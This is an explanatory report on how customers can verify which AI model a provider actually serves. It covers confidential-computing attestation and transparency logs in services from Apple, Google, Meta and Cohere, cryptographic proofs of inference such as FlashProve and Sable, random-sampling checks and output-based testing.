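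A transparency log is a public list that the operator can extend but cannot secretly rewrite. A typical log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, the structure Tinfoil uses for model weights, and publishes the root hash. In a log with a million entries, about 20 hashes are enough to prove that a given entry is in the tree. A similarly short proof shows that today's log still begins with all of yesterday's entries. An operator that had deleted or altered an old entry could not produce this second proof.

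Apple therefore can't briefly run a special build for one user and later deny that it existed. The user's device would reject the build unless Apple had logged it, and the entry would stay in the log. This works only if devices and researchers see the same log, because an operator could otherwise show them different logs.

Apple publishes the software itself within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the related software update becomes available first. A release may therefore handle real requests for weeks before outsiders can examine it. Its measurement is already in the log, though, so Apple can't later publish a different version and claim that it ran that one.

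According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, anyone with a suitable Mac can check the log's consistency, download a release's binaries (the compiled programs), and run them in a virtual machine. Apple has also released source code for some components, including the program that checks attestations on the user's device. It offers up to $1 million for a flaw that lets a remote attacker run arbitrary code, and up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code. Belfiore (2026), in *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple*, reports that an outside researcher received $150,000 for a flaw in the Private Cloud Compute software.

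Inspecting software cannot rule out tampering with the hardware. Apple photographs server components at high resolution during manufacturing and checks the machines again when they reach the data centre, while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple has also commissioned an independent audit of its controls over the system that provisions the servers. An outsider can read the auditor's report but cannot repeat these inspections from a Mac.

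### The move to Google's data centres

Until 2026, PCC ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. That June, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some new workloads would run on Google Cloud, using Intel processors with TDX and NVIDIA GPUs. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) explains that the servers also contain Google's Titan chip, which helps protect the start-up process. Apple still controls the PCC software, and its devices trust only software that Apple has approved.

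The new arrangement differs from an ordinary confidential virtual machine in three ways. First, Apple doesn't rely on the processor alone to protect the virtual machine from the host software running outside it, partly because an attacker who controls the host might learn secrets from side channels such as timing. Apple therefore extends its transparency requirements to everything from the firmware to the applications, and Apple and Google have built an open-source host system that outsiders can inspect.

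Apple also requires at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for any component that an attacker could use to steal user data, so someone who stole one vendor's signing keys could not forge the whole attestation. This also gives some protection against Google, which runs the data centres and makes the Titan chip, because another vendor's hardware must support the same claim. But having two vendors sign a measurement doesn't make the measured software any safer.

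The third addition is an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet. A chip maker's signature shows that a processor is genuine, but a genuine processor could be in an attacker's workshop. The ledger lets a verifier reject a genuine processor that isn't part of the fleet. Apple presents it as a defence against supply-chain attacks, but doesn't specify in its announcement who can read the entries or how a device uses them.

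Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview. It also promised to publish all the binaries, provide research tools, give researchers access to live servers in a research mode, and update its PCC Security Guide later in the year.

There is little public evidence of what Apple has delivered since then. In July, InfoQ (2026) still described the Google Cloud binaries as yet to be published. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' documents, reports in its *Change record* (2026) that Apple expanded the guide's front page on 7 July. Its comparison lists 45 new entries on subjects such as release transparency, image generation and the contents of an attestation, but none mentions Google Cloud, Intel or NVIDIA. ConductAtlas recorded another change on 14 August, which it classed as minor.

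The July update confirms only that Apple has expanded its documentation of PCC in general, not that researchers can inspect the Google Cloud version as they can the original. The pages behind those entries may contain more than their titles suggest, and Apple's deadline of "later this year" runs until the end of December.

One of the new entries, on "transitive trust", is relevant to any service that uses several machines. A PCC server can check the attestations of other servers on behalf of the user's device. The device then doesn't need to contact every machine that helps with an answer, but it depends on the first server's software to check the others correctly.

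### Google's Private AI Compute

Google's Private AI Compute also extends a phone's AI features to a data centre. The model runs on TPUs, AI chips that Google designs and builds. Servers in hardware-protected environments receive the prompt, choose a TPU system and filter the response.

In Google's system, the user's phone does much less to check the servers than it does in PCC. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. The phone encrypts its request to a public key that Google has built into the client software. A Google service called Keystore holds the matching private key and decrypts the request only for a server with a valid token. Borg Prime, the central system that manages tasks on Google's network, issues the token after checking the server's attestation. Google therefore runs the server, checks its attestation and controls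 the private key.

Anderson and colleagues work at NCC Group, a security company that Google hired to review the system. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the project in 2025: 21 on the architecture, 64 on selected components and 15 on the public report. They did not review the phone apps or the confidential-computing platform based on AMD's SEV-SNP. That platform isolates the servers that handle users' data, so they assumed that one of the system's main protections works.

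The review produced eleven findings, of which NCC rated three as medium risk, four as low and four as informational. Two of the medium-risk flaws could let an attacker overload part of the system, and the third could let someone use timing to link a request to a user. Google said it was fixing the first two and that the service's number of users made the third difficult to exploit.

Outsiders can check a transparency log in which Google publishes the hashes of its server programs before the programs handle traffic. NCC found that the verification tool repeated whatever text it received, so an attacker could make it display a false message that an entry was valid. Google later said it had fixed this. The instructions also didn't explain how to confirm that the signing keys were authentic, so the procedure would have accepted signatures from an attacker's keys. NCC was unsure whether some programs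 depended on configuration files that the log didn't track. If they did, Google could change a program's behaviour without changing its logged hash.

Auditors also needed access to Google's internal systems. According to Anderson and colleagues, only Google and the outside auditors it admitted could verify whether the components had been compromised. Even NCC lacked some permissions, so its consultants checked that crashing programs didn't save users' data by watching over a shared screen as Google triggered crashes.

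NCC concluded that the system gives strong protection against a rogue employee, but not against Google "as a whole organization". Google could make Borg Prime issue a token to a modified server that copied users' data. NCC considered some power of this kind unavoidable, because Google makes the chips that process the unencrypted prompts. That is reasonable as a point about hardware, but it doesn't explain why outsiders should be unable to check the software. Google seems to accept that they should be able to, since it plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence and more of the binaries. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper about running confidential AI services on widely available hardware, still described Google's assurances as difficult to verify in June 2026.

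### Meta's Private Processing and Cohere's Model Vault

Meta's Private Processing lets WhatsApp users apply Meta's AI to their messages, and the company promises that no one at Meta or WhatsApp can read them. *private ai clouds are the future of inference* quotes this promise and groups the service with Google's. Meta could change the model that summarises the messages without breaking this promise, because it covers only access to the messages.

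Cohere, which develops language models for businesses, leaves more of the checking to its customers. Its Model Vault Encrypted service runs models in confidential virtual machines. The customer runs a small program, called a proxy, that encrypts every request and does not connect if an attestation check fails.

According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, the processor determines who appraises the evidence. On AMD machines, the proxy sends a fresh nonce and checks the processor's evidence on the customer's side, but relies on NVIDIA's service to appraise the GPU. On Intel machines, Intel Trust Authority appraises the evidence and issues a signed token, which the proxy checks. Each response comes with an attestation certificate that the customer's own software can examine.

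The proxy compares the measurements with a policy, a list of approved values for a given software version. Cohere publishes these policies as signed releases. For AMD machines, the proxy installs a new policy only after checking its signature, which ties the release to Cohere's publishing process and to Rekor, a public transparency log. Cohere says its server software is open source and reproducibly built, so a customer can check the published measurements against the source code instead of studying a compiled program.

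The customer still has to do this work, or trust someone who has done it. Cohere writes the server software, the policies and the proxy, so its claim that the system can be trusted without taking the company's word is fair only if someone outside Cohere rebuilds the software and reads the code.

### Why a private service can still run the wrong model

A provider could put a large model and a small one in the same protected server, with approved software that uses the small model whenever demand is high but reports the large model's name with every answer. The privacy promise would hold for every request, because the prompt never leaves the server and nobody at the company can read it. Every measurement would also match its reference value, even though some customers who asked for the large model would get the small one.

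A hash of all the files wouldn't reveal this, because both models are on the approved list. The evidence would also have to show which model produced each answer, as the reports from the research system Omega do.

PCC protects the integrity of its model files in the same way as its code, so an intruder can't easily replace them. But in its two 2024 posts, Apple promises to log the measurements of "all code" without explaining whether changing only the weights would produce a new log entry. Researchers can run the server software with demonstration models, but this doesn't show which weights answer users' requests. The July 2026 guide also has an entry for settings and files that Apple can use to manage a server's behaviour without restarting it, so even a complete record of what was present at start-up might miss part of the configuration in use.

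Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security company's assessment of the design, raised this uncertainty early by relaying the cryptographer Matthew Green's question about which machine-learning code and binaries Apple would release. Trail of Bits had developed Sleepy Pickles, an attack that replaces a model's weights as a program loads them. Such an attack can change the weights in memory while leaving the approved serving program unaltered.

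Cohere's documentation similarly has no entry for the weights in its list of what each measurement register covers, which includes the kernel, the main file system, the container policy and the inference software. If the weights are part of the measured file system, its hash covers them indirectly, but if the server downloads them later, the published measurements might stay the same when the model changes. Cohere's *Security Model* page lists the model provider as the supplier of the weights and describes the service's goal as keeping prompts and responses hidden from every party involved.

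| Service | What the evidence covers | Who publishes reference values | Who can check | Does it identify the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private Cloud Compute (Apple's servers) | All code on the server | Apple, in a public log | The user's device and outside researchers | Apple's 2024 posts leave this unclear |
| Private AI Compute | Server programs | Google, in a published ledger | Google and auditors it admits (as of the 2025 review) | NCC describes hashes only for programs |
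| Model Vault Encrypted | Firmware, operating system, inference software and container policy | Cohere, in signed releases | The customer's proxy, with help from NVIDIA or Intel | Cohere lists no separate measurement |
| Tinfoil's open-weight service | Firmware, operating system, configuration and weights | Tinfoil, though customers can recompute the values | The customer's software | Yes |

Tinfoil's row shows that the technology can identify a model whose weights are public. If Apple or Cohere logged a hash of its secret weights, customers could tell when the model changed but not which model it was.

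Privacy features can help or hinder other ways of checking a model. Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) hides users' identities from the load balancer, so Apple would find it hard to send a known auditor to one model and everyone else to another. But PCC also deletes each request after answering it, so an inspector who arrived a month later would have no past prompts and answers to compare with the approved model.

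### Who approves the approved software

Apple writes the PCC software, signs it and adds it to the log. A matching log entry shows that Apple has approved the release and can't secretly withdraw that approval. It doesn't show whether the release contains a flaw or whether Apple has replaced a model with a cheaper one. If Apple approved a bad release for everyone, every device would accept it until a researcher found the problem and Apple stopped approving the release.

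A log therefore deters a provider mainly when outsiders can understand what its entries refer to. A hash in Google's ledger helps an outsider little without the matching program. Apple publishes its program, and Cohere lets customers rebuild its program from source code. But reading a large program takes skill and time, and neither company's log shows whether anyone has done it.

In June 2026, Lugani and Narjala announced in *Verifiable, private AI* that customers of Google's Confidential Space, a protected environment for sharing data and running joint computations, could use Intel Trust Authority as the verifier, so they no longer have to rely on Google to appraise evidence from its own machines. Intel can refuse to approve a machine whose measurements don't match the customer's policy, but somebody still has to choose the right measurements for that policy.

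A customer may also need to check the verifier. Intel's Faithful Verification service provides cryptographic evidence that the programs behind Intel Trust Authority ran unmodified, which guards against a rogue operator at Intel. The evidence comes from SGX, Intel's older form of protected environment, so a customer who doubts Intel's hardware gains little from it.

### What the major APIs offer

In September 2026, Ansari reported that none of the four large model services in his survey offered attested inference through its API. He relied on the companies' documentation as of 22 May 2026.

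| Provider | Confidential-computing products | Attested inference through the model API |
|---|---|---|
| Google Vertex AI | Confidential virtual machines and an attestation service | Not offered for Gemini or partner models |
| Amazon Bedrock | Nitro Enclaves, through Amazon's wider cloud business | Not offered |
| Anthropic | None documented | None documented |
| OpenAI | None documented | None documented |

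Google and Amazon rent out protected computers but don't offer the same protection for calls to the models they host. Google's Vertex AI supports confidential virtual machines in Workbench, its environment for developing models, but not for ordinary requests to Gemini. Private AI Compute doesn't fill this gap, because it serves features on Google's phones. Anthropic's position is perhaps more surprising, since it had already published a design for confidential inference with Pattern Labs.

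Ansari thinks attested inference is achievable within two to three years and says product decisions, rather than missing technology, are holding it back. The performance figures for recent GPUs support this view, as does Cohere's service. He left out Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service because he considered it largely a version of OpenAI's, so his survey doesn't show what Microsoft offers. *private ai clouds are the future of inference* gives one writer's forecast of about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private AI clouds by mid-2027. Such a service could keep prompts private without showing which weights it runs.

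Customers who can't wait may be able to build an attested service themselves. Google's open-source Prompt Encryption SDKs, which Lugani and Narjala announced in June 2026, encrypt prompts between a customer's application and an inference server running in a protected environment. The application checks the server's attestation before sending anything. The customer would also have to add a measurement of the model's weights, which is possible only if it can obtain them. This rules out Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's closed models.

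## Cryptographic proofs that an answer came from a committed model

A server that holds two approved models can pass every hardware check and still answer with the smaller one. A cryptographic proof system avoids this problem by having the provider publish a commitment to its model's weights once, then attach to each answer a proof that those weights produced it. The provider cannot make a valid proof for a smaller model's answer unless the committed model would have given exactly the same answer.

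The strongest argument for this method is that the customer has to trust very little. Attestation depends on the chip maker's keys and on the chip's resistance to tampering. In *Sable*, which describes one proof system, Solberg (2026) argues that a cryptographic proof is the only method that rests solely on cryptographic assumptions. Anyone can check the proof at any later time without having the weights, and its validity doesn't depend on who owns the server, who has the administrator's password or which chips are inside.

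A customer can also pass a proof on with the answer, while an attested connection provides evidence only to the customer using it. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* gives the example of a developer who wants to show others that an advanced cybersecurity model has checked their software library.

The customer still has to trust the mathematics and the program that checks the proof, and has to know that the published commitment belongs to the right model. Everyone must also see the same commitment, which a transparency log could ensure.

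### The statement behind the proof

Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, set out the usual arrangement. The architecture A (the number, size and arrangement of the layers) is public, and so is the commitment c. The customer knows the prompt x and the answer y. The weights W are secret. The provider sends y with a proof π, and the customer runs a program

Verify(A, x, y, c, π),

which accepts or rejects. Acceptance means that there are weights W and a secret random number r for which

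Com(W, r) = c and F(A, W, x) = y.

Here Com is the commitment function, and F(A, W, x) is the answer that architecture A gives with weights W on prompt x. Both conditions are necessary. A provider that had to prove only the second could use any weights. Proving only the first would show that the provider has the committed model, but not that the model produced the answer.

A proof system should have three properties. Completeness means that an honest provider can always produce a proof that passes. Soundness means that a dishonest provider has only a negligible chance of getting a proof of a false statement to pass. Zero-knowledge means that the proof reveals nothing about W beyond the truth of the statement. Sable is not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of its proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, so Sable is suitable only for open-weight models.

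The prompt x has to include all of the model's input. A customer who doesn't know the provider's system prompt cannot fill in x completely, so the proof system has to treat the hidden part as another secret and commit to it as well. Most services also choose each token partly at random, so Sable adds a random seed to the statement and derives it from a number the client supplies. Otherwise, the provider could try many seeds and return the answer it preferred.

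Systems differ in how much of an answer they cover. FlashProve, a research prototype that Anthropic released on 2 November 2026, by default proves one token per request, the one the model ranks highest after the text so far. According to Solberg, FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and an answer the provider cut short passes as a shorter answer. A Sable proof covers every token and the rule for when to stop. Solberg is comparing a rival system with his own, but Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, also reports that FlashProve's main benchmark checked one token per request. Anthropic's researchers also tested checking every token and found no measurable difference in speed.

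### Turning a network into equations

A neural network consists mostly of multiplication and addition, which are easy to write as equations. The conversion works roughly as follows:

1. The designers replace the weights and all the intermediate values with whole numbers and fix a rule for every rounding step. Each operation then has exactly one correct result.

2. They write an equation for each operation. If a neuron receives the inputs 5 and 4 with weights 3 and −2, its sum z must satisfy z = 3 × 5 − 2 × 4 = 7.

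3. They add equations for rounding. To divide z by 4 and round to the nearest whole number q, the system requires z + 2 = 4q + t, where t is between 0 and 3. For z = 7, the only solution is q = 2 and t = 1. Without the limit on t, the provider could claim that q was 1 and t was 5.

4. They use tables for functions that have no simple equation, such as exponentials. The table lists every permitted input with its output, and the provider proves that each pair it used is in the table. Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, uses tables of 65,536 entries.

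5. The provider runs the model, records every intermediate value and commits to the whole record, which is called the trace.

The verifier now has to check that the trace satisfies all the equations. Sable's trace for 16,384 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with about 32 billion weights, contains about 600 billion numbers. Reading them one by one would be too much work, so the verifier checks the equations together.

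Each equation has an error, the difference between its two sides, which should be zero. The system combines the errors into one polynomial that is zero everywhere only if every error is zero, and the verifier tests it at a random point. Suppose there are 2³⁰ equations, or about a billion. The polynomial then needs 30 variables, each appearing only to the first power. If even one equation is false, the chance that the polynomial happens to be zero at the random point is at most

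30 / (number of values each variable can take).

Sable draws these random values from a set of about 2¹²⁴, so the chance is less than 2⁻¹¹⁹. The full protocol has other possible sources of error, and Solberg puts its overall soundness error at 2⁻¹⁰³.

To evaluate the polynomial alone, the verifier would need the whole trace. A method called sumcheck lets the provider do most of the computation instead. In each round, the provider sends a short polynomial and the verifier replies with a random number. Each round halves the number of terms left to check, so a sum of 4,096 products takes 12 rounds. At the end, the verifier needs only a few values, which the provider must prove are consistent with its commitment.

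The provider has to commit to the trace before it learns the random numbers, or it could construct a false trace that passes at those points. In practice, it computes each random number by hashing everything it has sent so far. Changing the trace then changes the random numbers, and anyone can repeat the check later without contacting the provider.

Proof systems calculate with remainders after division by a prime number p, so 5 and p + 5 count as the same number. A provider could also exploit this to pass verification with a wrong result. Sable's prime is about 2.1 billion, which is large enough for a sum of 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit numbers, since that sum can reach only about 537 million. Solberg had to prove a similar bound for every step of the model.

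### The integer model and the model customers use

Commercial services normally use floating-point numbers, which are rounded to a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. On a GPU, this order varies with the software version and the number of requests processed together. The same weights and prompt can therefore produce a different token, which can change the rest of the answer. Most proofs cover an integer version of the model for this reason.

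The integer version of a model is usable but can differ noticeably from the original. Solberg compared Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B with the usual 16-bit floating-point model on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. Both ranked the same token highest at 86.3% of positions. The integer version's perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, was 8.3% higher, while a common 8-bit floating-point format raised it by 0.7%. The integer versions of two newer Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU, which covers exam questions in many subjects, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems.

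For FlashProve, Solberg cites disagreement at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of text. Even at the lower rate, if disagreements were independent, a 100-token answer would match throughout with probability 0.932¹⁰⁰, or less than one in a thousand. This fits Ticong's report that none of 192 stored answers from ordinary floating-point software matched FlashProve's integer model at every position. A mismatch of this kind is therefore not evidence that the model was substituted.

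A provider could solve the problem by serving the integer model itself. Sable includes software for this, which generates text as fast as the 8-bit floating-point version when handling one request and at 79% of its speed when handling 32. Prompt processing is 2.7 times slower with 32 requests. An auditor would also have to test the integer model, because results for the 16-bit version come from a different served configuration.

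Alternatively, the verifier could accept any token that the integer model ranks near the top, rather than only the top-ranked one. FlashProve offers this option. It lets more honest answers pass, but probably also more answers from similar models, including a quantized or lightly retrained version of the committed one.

Divergence also causes a privacy problem. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that an honest provider may be unable to prove an answer when the two versions disagree. Whether they disagree depends on hidden values inside the model, so someone who sends enough prompts and records which proofs fail could learn something about those values.

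### What a proof costs

zkLLM, a system published in 2024, could prove a single run of a model with up to 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. A later comparison, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), reports that zkLLM took 388 seconds on Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion weights. ZKML, another 2024 system, needed about an hour for a version of the much smaller GPT-2.

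Systems from late 2026 are much faster. Anthropic tested one of them, FlashProve, on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports Anthropic's comparison with VerInf, an earlier system that took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model. At FlashProve's rate, proving 1,000 tokens takes about nine seconds.

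| System | Model | Reported proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds per proof | Yes |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | About 22 seconds on a CPU | Yes |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens on one RTX PRO 6000 | No |

The times are not directly comparable because the hardware and text lengths differ. Solberg adjusts for the number of weights and tokens and finds Sable 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, although Sable ran on a newer GPU, which accounts for part of the difference.

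Proving an answer takes far longer than producing it. Song, citing Anthropic's paper, reports that proving takes about 71 to 93 times as long per GPU as prefill (processing the prompt) on a server with eight H100 GPUs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives about 72 times across runs and 94 times at the heaviest load. Both sets of figures come from Anthropic's own tests. Processing a prompt usually takes less GPU time per token than writing an answer, so the ratio would probably be lower for a service that writes long answers. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove tokens as its own software takes to compute them. Solberg estimates that a proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices.

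Gong and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the provider answers immediately and an auditor later selects some answers for proof. If a proof takes 72 times as much computation as the original answer, proving one answer in a thousand adds about 7% to the provider's total computation. This deters cheating only if the provider can't predict which answers the auditor will choose.

The customer's burden is modest by comparison. A FlashProve proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 MB, and checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one. The customer also downloads a 6.5 MB commitment once. Sable's proofs are larger, from 106 to 477 MiB, and take 19 to 56 seconds to check on one processor core. These sizes and checking times are acceptable for an auditor but impractical for every message in a chat.

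NanoZK makes a separate proof for each layer of the model and links the proofs in a chain. The proof for layer 2 shows that the layer's weights, W₂, turn layer 1's output, h₁, into layer 2's output, h₂, and it includes commitments to both outputs. The proof for layer 3 must start from the same commitment to h₂, so the provider can't swap in another model's values between layers. Separate machines can prove different layers at the same time, and the proofs for a 12-layer model total only about 83 KB.

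Wang's measurements cover small models. On a processor without a GPU, one complete layer took 94 seconds at a width of 128 (each token's internal representation has 128 numbers). For GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, Wang has only a projection of about 68 seconds per layer on a GPU, or 14 minutes for 12 layers one after another. He recommends the method for medical, legal and regulatory decisions that can wait several minutes, not for conversation.

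Long texts are hard for all these systems. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured proving times on GPT-2 models and found that they depended much more on the length of the text than on the precision of the weights. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, about two pages of English and much less than many real conversations. Sable proved a sequence of 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds. Attention, the step in which each token draws on the earlier ones, accounts for about half the work at that length, and the work it requires grows with the square of the length.

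A bug in the checking software could also let a false proof pass. Anthropic and its collaborators wrote a verifier in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, and proved that it accepts only statements covered by their soundness theorem. Customers would normally use a faster C++ version without this guarantee, although the two agreed on every test proof. Anthropic also warns that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code may not match exactly. A bug in the provider's proving program is less serious for the customer, because a correct verifier would still reject a false statement. Such a bug could still leak the provider's weights, however, as could the time each proof takes, a risk that Anthropic left out of this version.

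Nobody seems about to offer such proofs commercially for a large model. Ticong reports that the FlashProve repository describes the code as an unmaintained research artifact, and UA.News reports that no laboratory, including Anthropic, currently plans to deploy FlashProve.

### Checking random parts of the computation

Some schemes require much less computation because they still commit to the trace but prove only parts of it. The provider runs the model, stores the intermediate values in a Merkle tree and sends the verifier the root hash. The verifier then picks some steps at random. For each step, the provider reveals the inputs, the output and the hashes that tie them to the root, and the verifier recomputes the step with the committed weights.

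Suppose a share s of the steps is wrong. One random check misses the problem with probability 1 − s. If the verifier makes k independent checks, all of them miss with probability (1 − s)ᵏ, so the chance of detection is

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

When half the steps are wrong (s = 0.5), one check detects the fraud half the time, and ten checks detect it with probability 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. When a tenth are wrong (s = 0.1), ten checks detect it with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. A 99% chance of detection requires 7 checks when s = 0.5, 44 when s = 0.1, and about 4,600 when one step in a thousand is wrong (s = 0.001).

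The same formula works for whole answers. An auditor who fully verifies 44 randomly chosen answers has a 99% chance of catching a provider that substitutes another model for 10% of its answers.

*Seal, then sample*, a September 2026 paper by Lim and Yong, shows how slow it can be to prove even the selected parts. According to Song, their system took 1,259 seconds to prove 5 of the 163 blocks in a run of Llama-2-70B. Only three of those five were random samples from inside the model. Three random checks detect the fraud 87.5% of the time if half of the blocks are wrong, but only 27% of the time if a tenth are.

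The protocol by Anchuri and colleagues needs much less computation because the provider reveals the sampled values instead of proving anything about them in zero knowledge. Committing to a trace of Llama-2-7B took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. The two methods give different guarantees, since zkLLM's proof covers every step and hides the weights.

Anchuri and colleagues first considered checking single neurons at random. If a neuron's value is a, its inputs are a₁, a₂ and so on, and φ is a fixed function that the network applies to each sum, the check is

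a = φ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …).

They found that when two models disagree, the inconsistencies tend to show up only in the later layers. Most random checks would land elsewhere, so the share s would be small even for a completely different model. Their protocol therefore starts at a random output neuron, checks it, moves to one of its inputs at random, and continues until it reaches the prompt. This path links the answer to the prompt, which the provider can't alter.

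In experiments on Llama-2-7B and ResNet-18 image classifiers, this test never missed a model that behaved very differently. It also detected every attempt to forge traces, including attempts that adjusted the internal values until they fitted the false answer. But these experiments don't prove that no better attack exists. The formal guarantee also covers only models whose behaviour differs substantially, so a concealed update could stay below that threshold and might still matter a great deal to an auditor.

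Anchuri and colleagues also describe a version with two competing servers, at least one of which must be honest. If the servers give different answers, they search for the first step at which their traces differ, halving the range each time. For a million steps this takes about 20 rounds, and the client then checks only that step.

*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) proposes another light scheme, which arranges the model's internal values in a multidimensional grid and commits to a polynomial that passes through all of them. The verifier chooses the layers that seem most important for the output and asks the provider to open the commitment at those layers. For LLaMA2, this added 0.97% to the provider's inference time. Verification took 0.12% of the inference time, without a GPU.

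This low overhead comes with two drawbacks. First, somebody has to generate the scheme's public parameters from secret numbers and then destroy those numbers, because anyone who kept them could forge openings. Second, an opening shows only that a value is the one the provider committed to, not that the claimed model produced it. Baser and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier catches a wrong answer only with some probability, which depends on the points the verifier chooses.

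### Sampling for closed models

FlashProve-Next combines random sampling with zero-knowledge proofs. It is meant to let a provider keep its ordinary floating-point software and hide its weights, system prompt and reasoning. Despite the name, it comes from one independent researcher, Song, not from Anthropic. He published it in November 2026, and it hasn't been peer reviewed.

The provider's software records the inputs and outputs of each block while the model answers. Afterwards, the provider commits to the record and proves that a random sample of blocks is correct within a small margin for rounding. Each check starts from the block's recorded inputs, so rounding differences don't build up over the whole model as they do when an integer version runs from start to finish. In tests on five models, none of the 1.85 million honestly computed blocks of the main calculations fell outside the margin.

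In the standard mode, the provider computes the random choices itself by hashing its commitment. A dishonest provider could keep making new commitments until the sample missed the bad blocks. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ such attempts and wants the overall chance of cheating successfully to be below 2⁻⁴⁰. If half the work is wrong, 105 samples all miss with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵, and 2⁶⁴ attempts raise this to at most 2⁻⁴¹. FlashProve-Next draws three sets of 105 samples, or 315 in total.

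| Share of bad work the verifier wants to catch | Samples for a 99% chance in one attempt | FlashProve-Next's samples (three sets) | Approximate cost relative to the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 315 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 13 | 615 | 1.95 |
| 0.2 | 21 | 981 | 3.1 |
| 0.1 | 44 | 2,073 | 6.6 |

The default threshold of 0.5 is lenient. A provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every answer without exceeding it. Song argues that the usual ways of saving money affect nearly everything. Sending a request to a cheaper model makes every block wrong, and quantizing the whole model affects every large multiplication. That seems reasonable for ordinary commercial substitution, but not for a provider that designs its cheating around the threshold, so a regulator would probably want a lower one.

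Fewer samples are enough if the client provides the randomness after the provider has committed, because the provider can then no longer retry in private until the samples miss its cheating. Song's version uses 153 samples and aims for a chance below one in a million that cheating goes undetected. On Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, proving took 450 seconds of GPU time. Including preparation, the total was about 103 times as long as producing the answer. The proof was 8 MiB and took about 11 seconds to check. Sampling therefore hasn't yet made zero-knowledge proofs fast, and Song suggests proving about 1% of answers.

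He also tested 13 forms of cheating or tampering on this model, including skipped layers, 4-bit weights, a shortened context and an altered system prompt. Using only 12 samples, the verifier rejected all 13 and accepted the honest answer. On a model with 4 billion weights, the full system ran with six samples, too few for the stated security level. A test on a 30-billion-weight model covered one component and disclosed some of the weights, so it wasn't a complete proof for a closed model.

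Part of the privacy argument is also unfinished. Song has machine-checked proofs for many pieces of the design, but lists a full proof that the newest, fastest version is zero-knowledge as open. Until someone completes it, a provider can't be sure that that version's proofs keep its weights secret.

### Which model is behind the commitment

Gong and colleagues point out that a valid proof for private weights does not establish how much computing the provider did. The proof only ties the answer to whatever weights the provider chose to commit to, which outsiders cannot see. As with a logged hash of secret weights, a customer can tell whether the model has changed but must trust the provider about which model it is.

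A provider can no longer choose the weights to suit itself when their hash is publicly known. If the hash belongs to a published open-weight model, anyone can download the file, examine it and measure what it costs to run. Gong and colleagues exclude such cases from their analysis. Sable's commitment is a Merkle root that anyone can recompute from the published weights, so a customer can confirm which model it represents. FlashProve's commitment includes secret randomness, so an outsider can't recompute it.

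For a closed model, an auditor given the weights and the random number behind the commitment could fill the gap by recomputing the commitment and publishing it with the test results, much like the signed hash and verdict in Imamura's proposal. In FlashProve, one commitment covers about 16 million requests, after which the provider must make a new one. The auditor would have to return to check each new commitment, because an outsider can't tell whether it contains the same weights.

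## Checking a model by its outputs

Unlike attestation or a cryptographic proof, an output check needs no help from the provider. The customer needs only an account, some prompts and something to compare the answers with. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) audited commercial services this way for less than a dollar per audit.

Output checks also examine what users receive. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes one of Anthropic's 2025 bugs, which for weeks kept the service from choosing the most likely next token. Some users who wrote in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters. A hash of the weights would have matched throughout, so it would not have revealed the bug.

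A good basis for comparison is hard to find. A checker with a copy of the weights can work out what the model should have written. Anyone with a suitable GPU could do this for an open-weight model, but only the developer, or an auditor the developer gives access to, can do it for a closed one. Everyone else can only compare one set of answers with another.

### Why identical weights can give different text

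Comparing a service's answers with those from a trusted copy of the model doesn't work as a test, even with the temperature set to zero to remove chance from the choice of words. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried it with 100 prompts on two open-weight models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and the answers from commercial services never exactly matched their own. Even a single machine may give different answers to the same prompt. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which 1,000 runs of one prompt on the same software at temperature zero produced 80 different answers.

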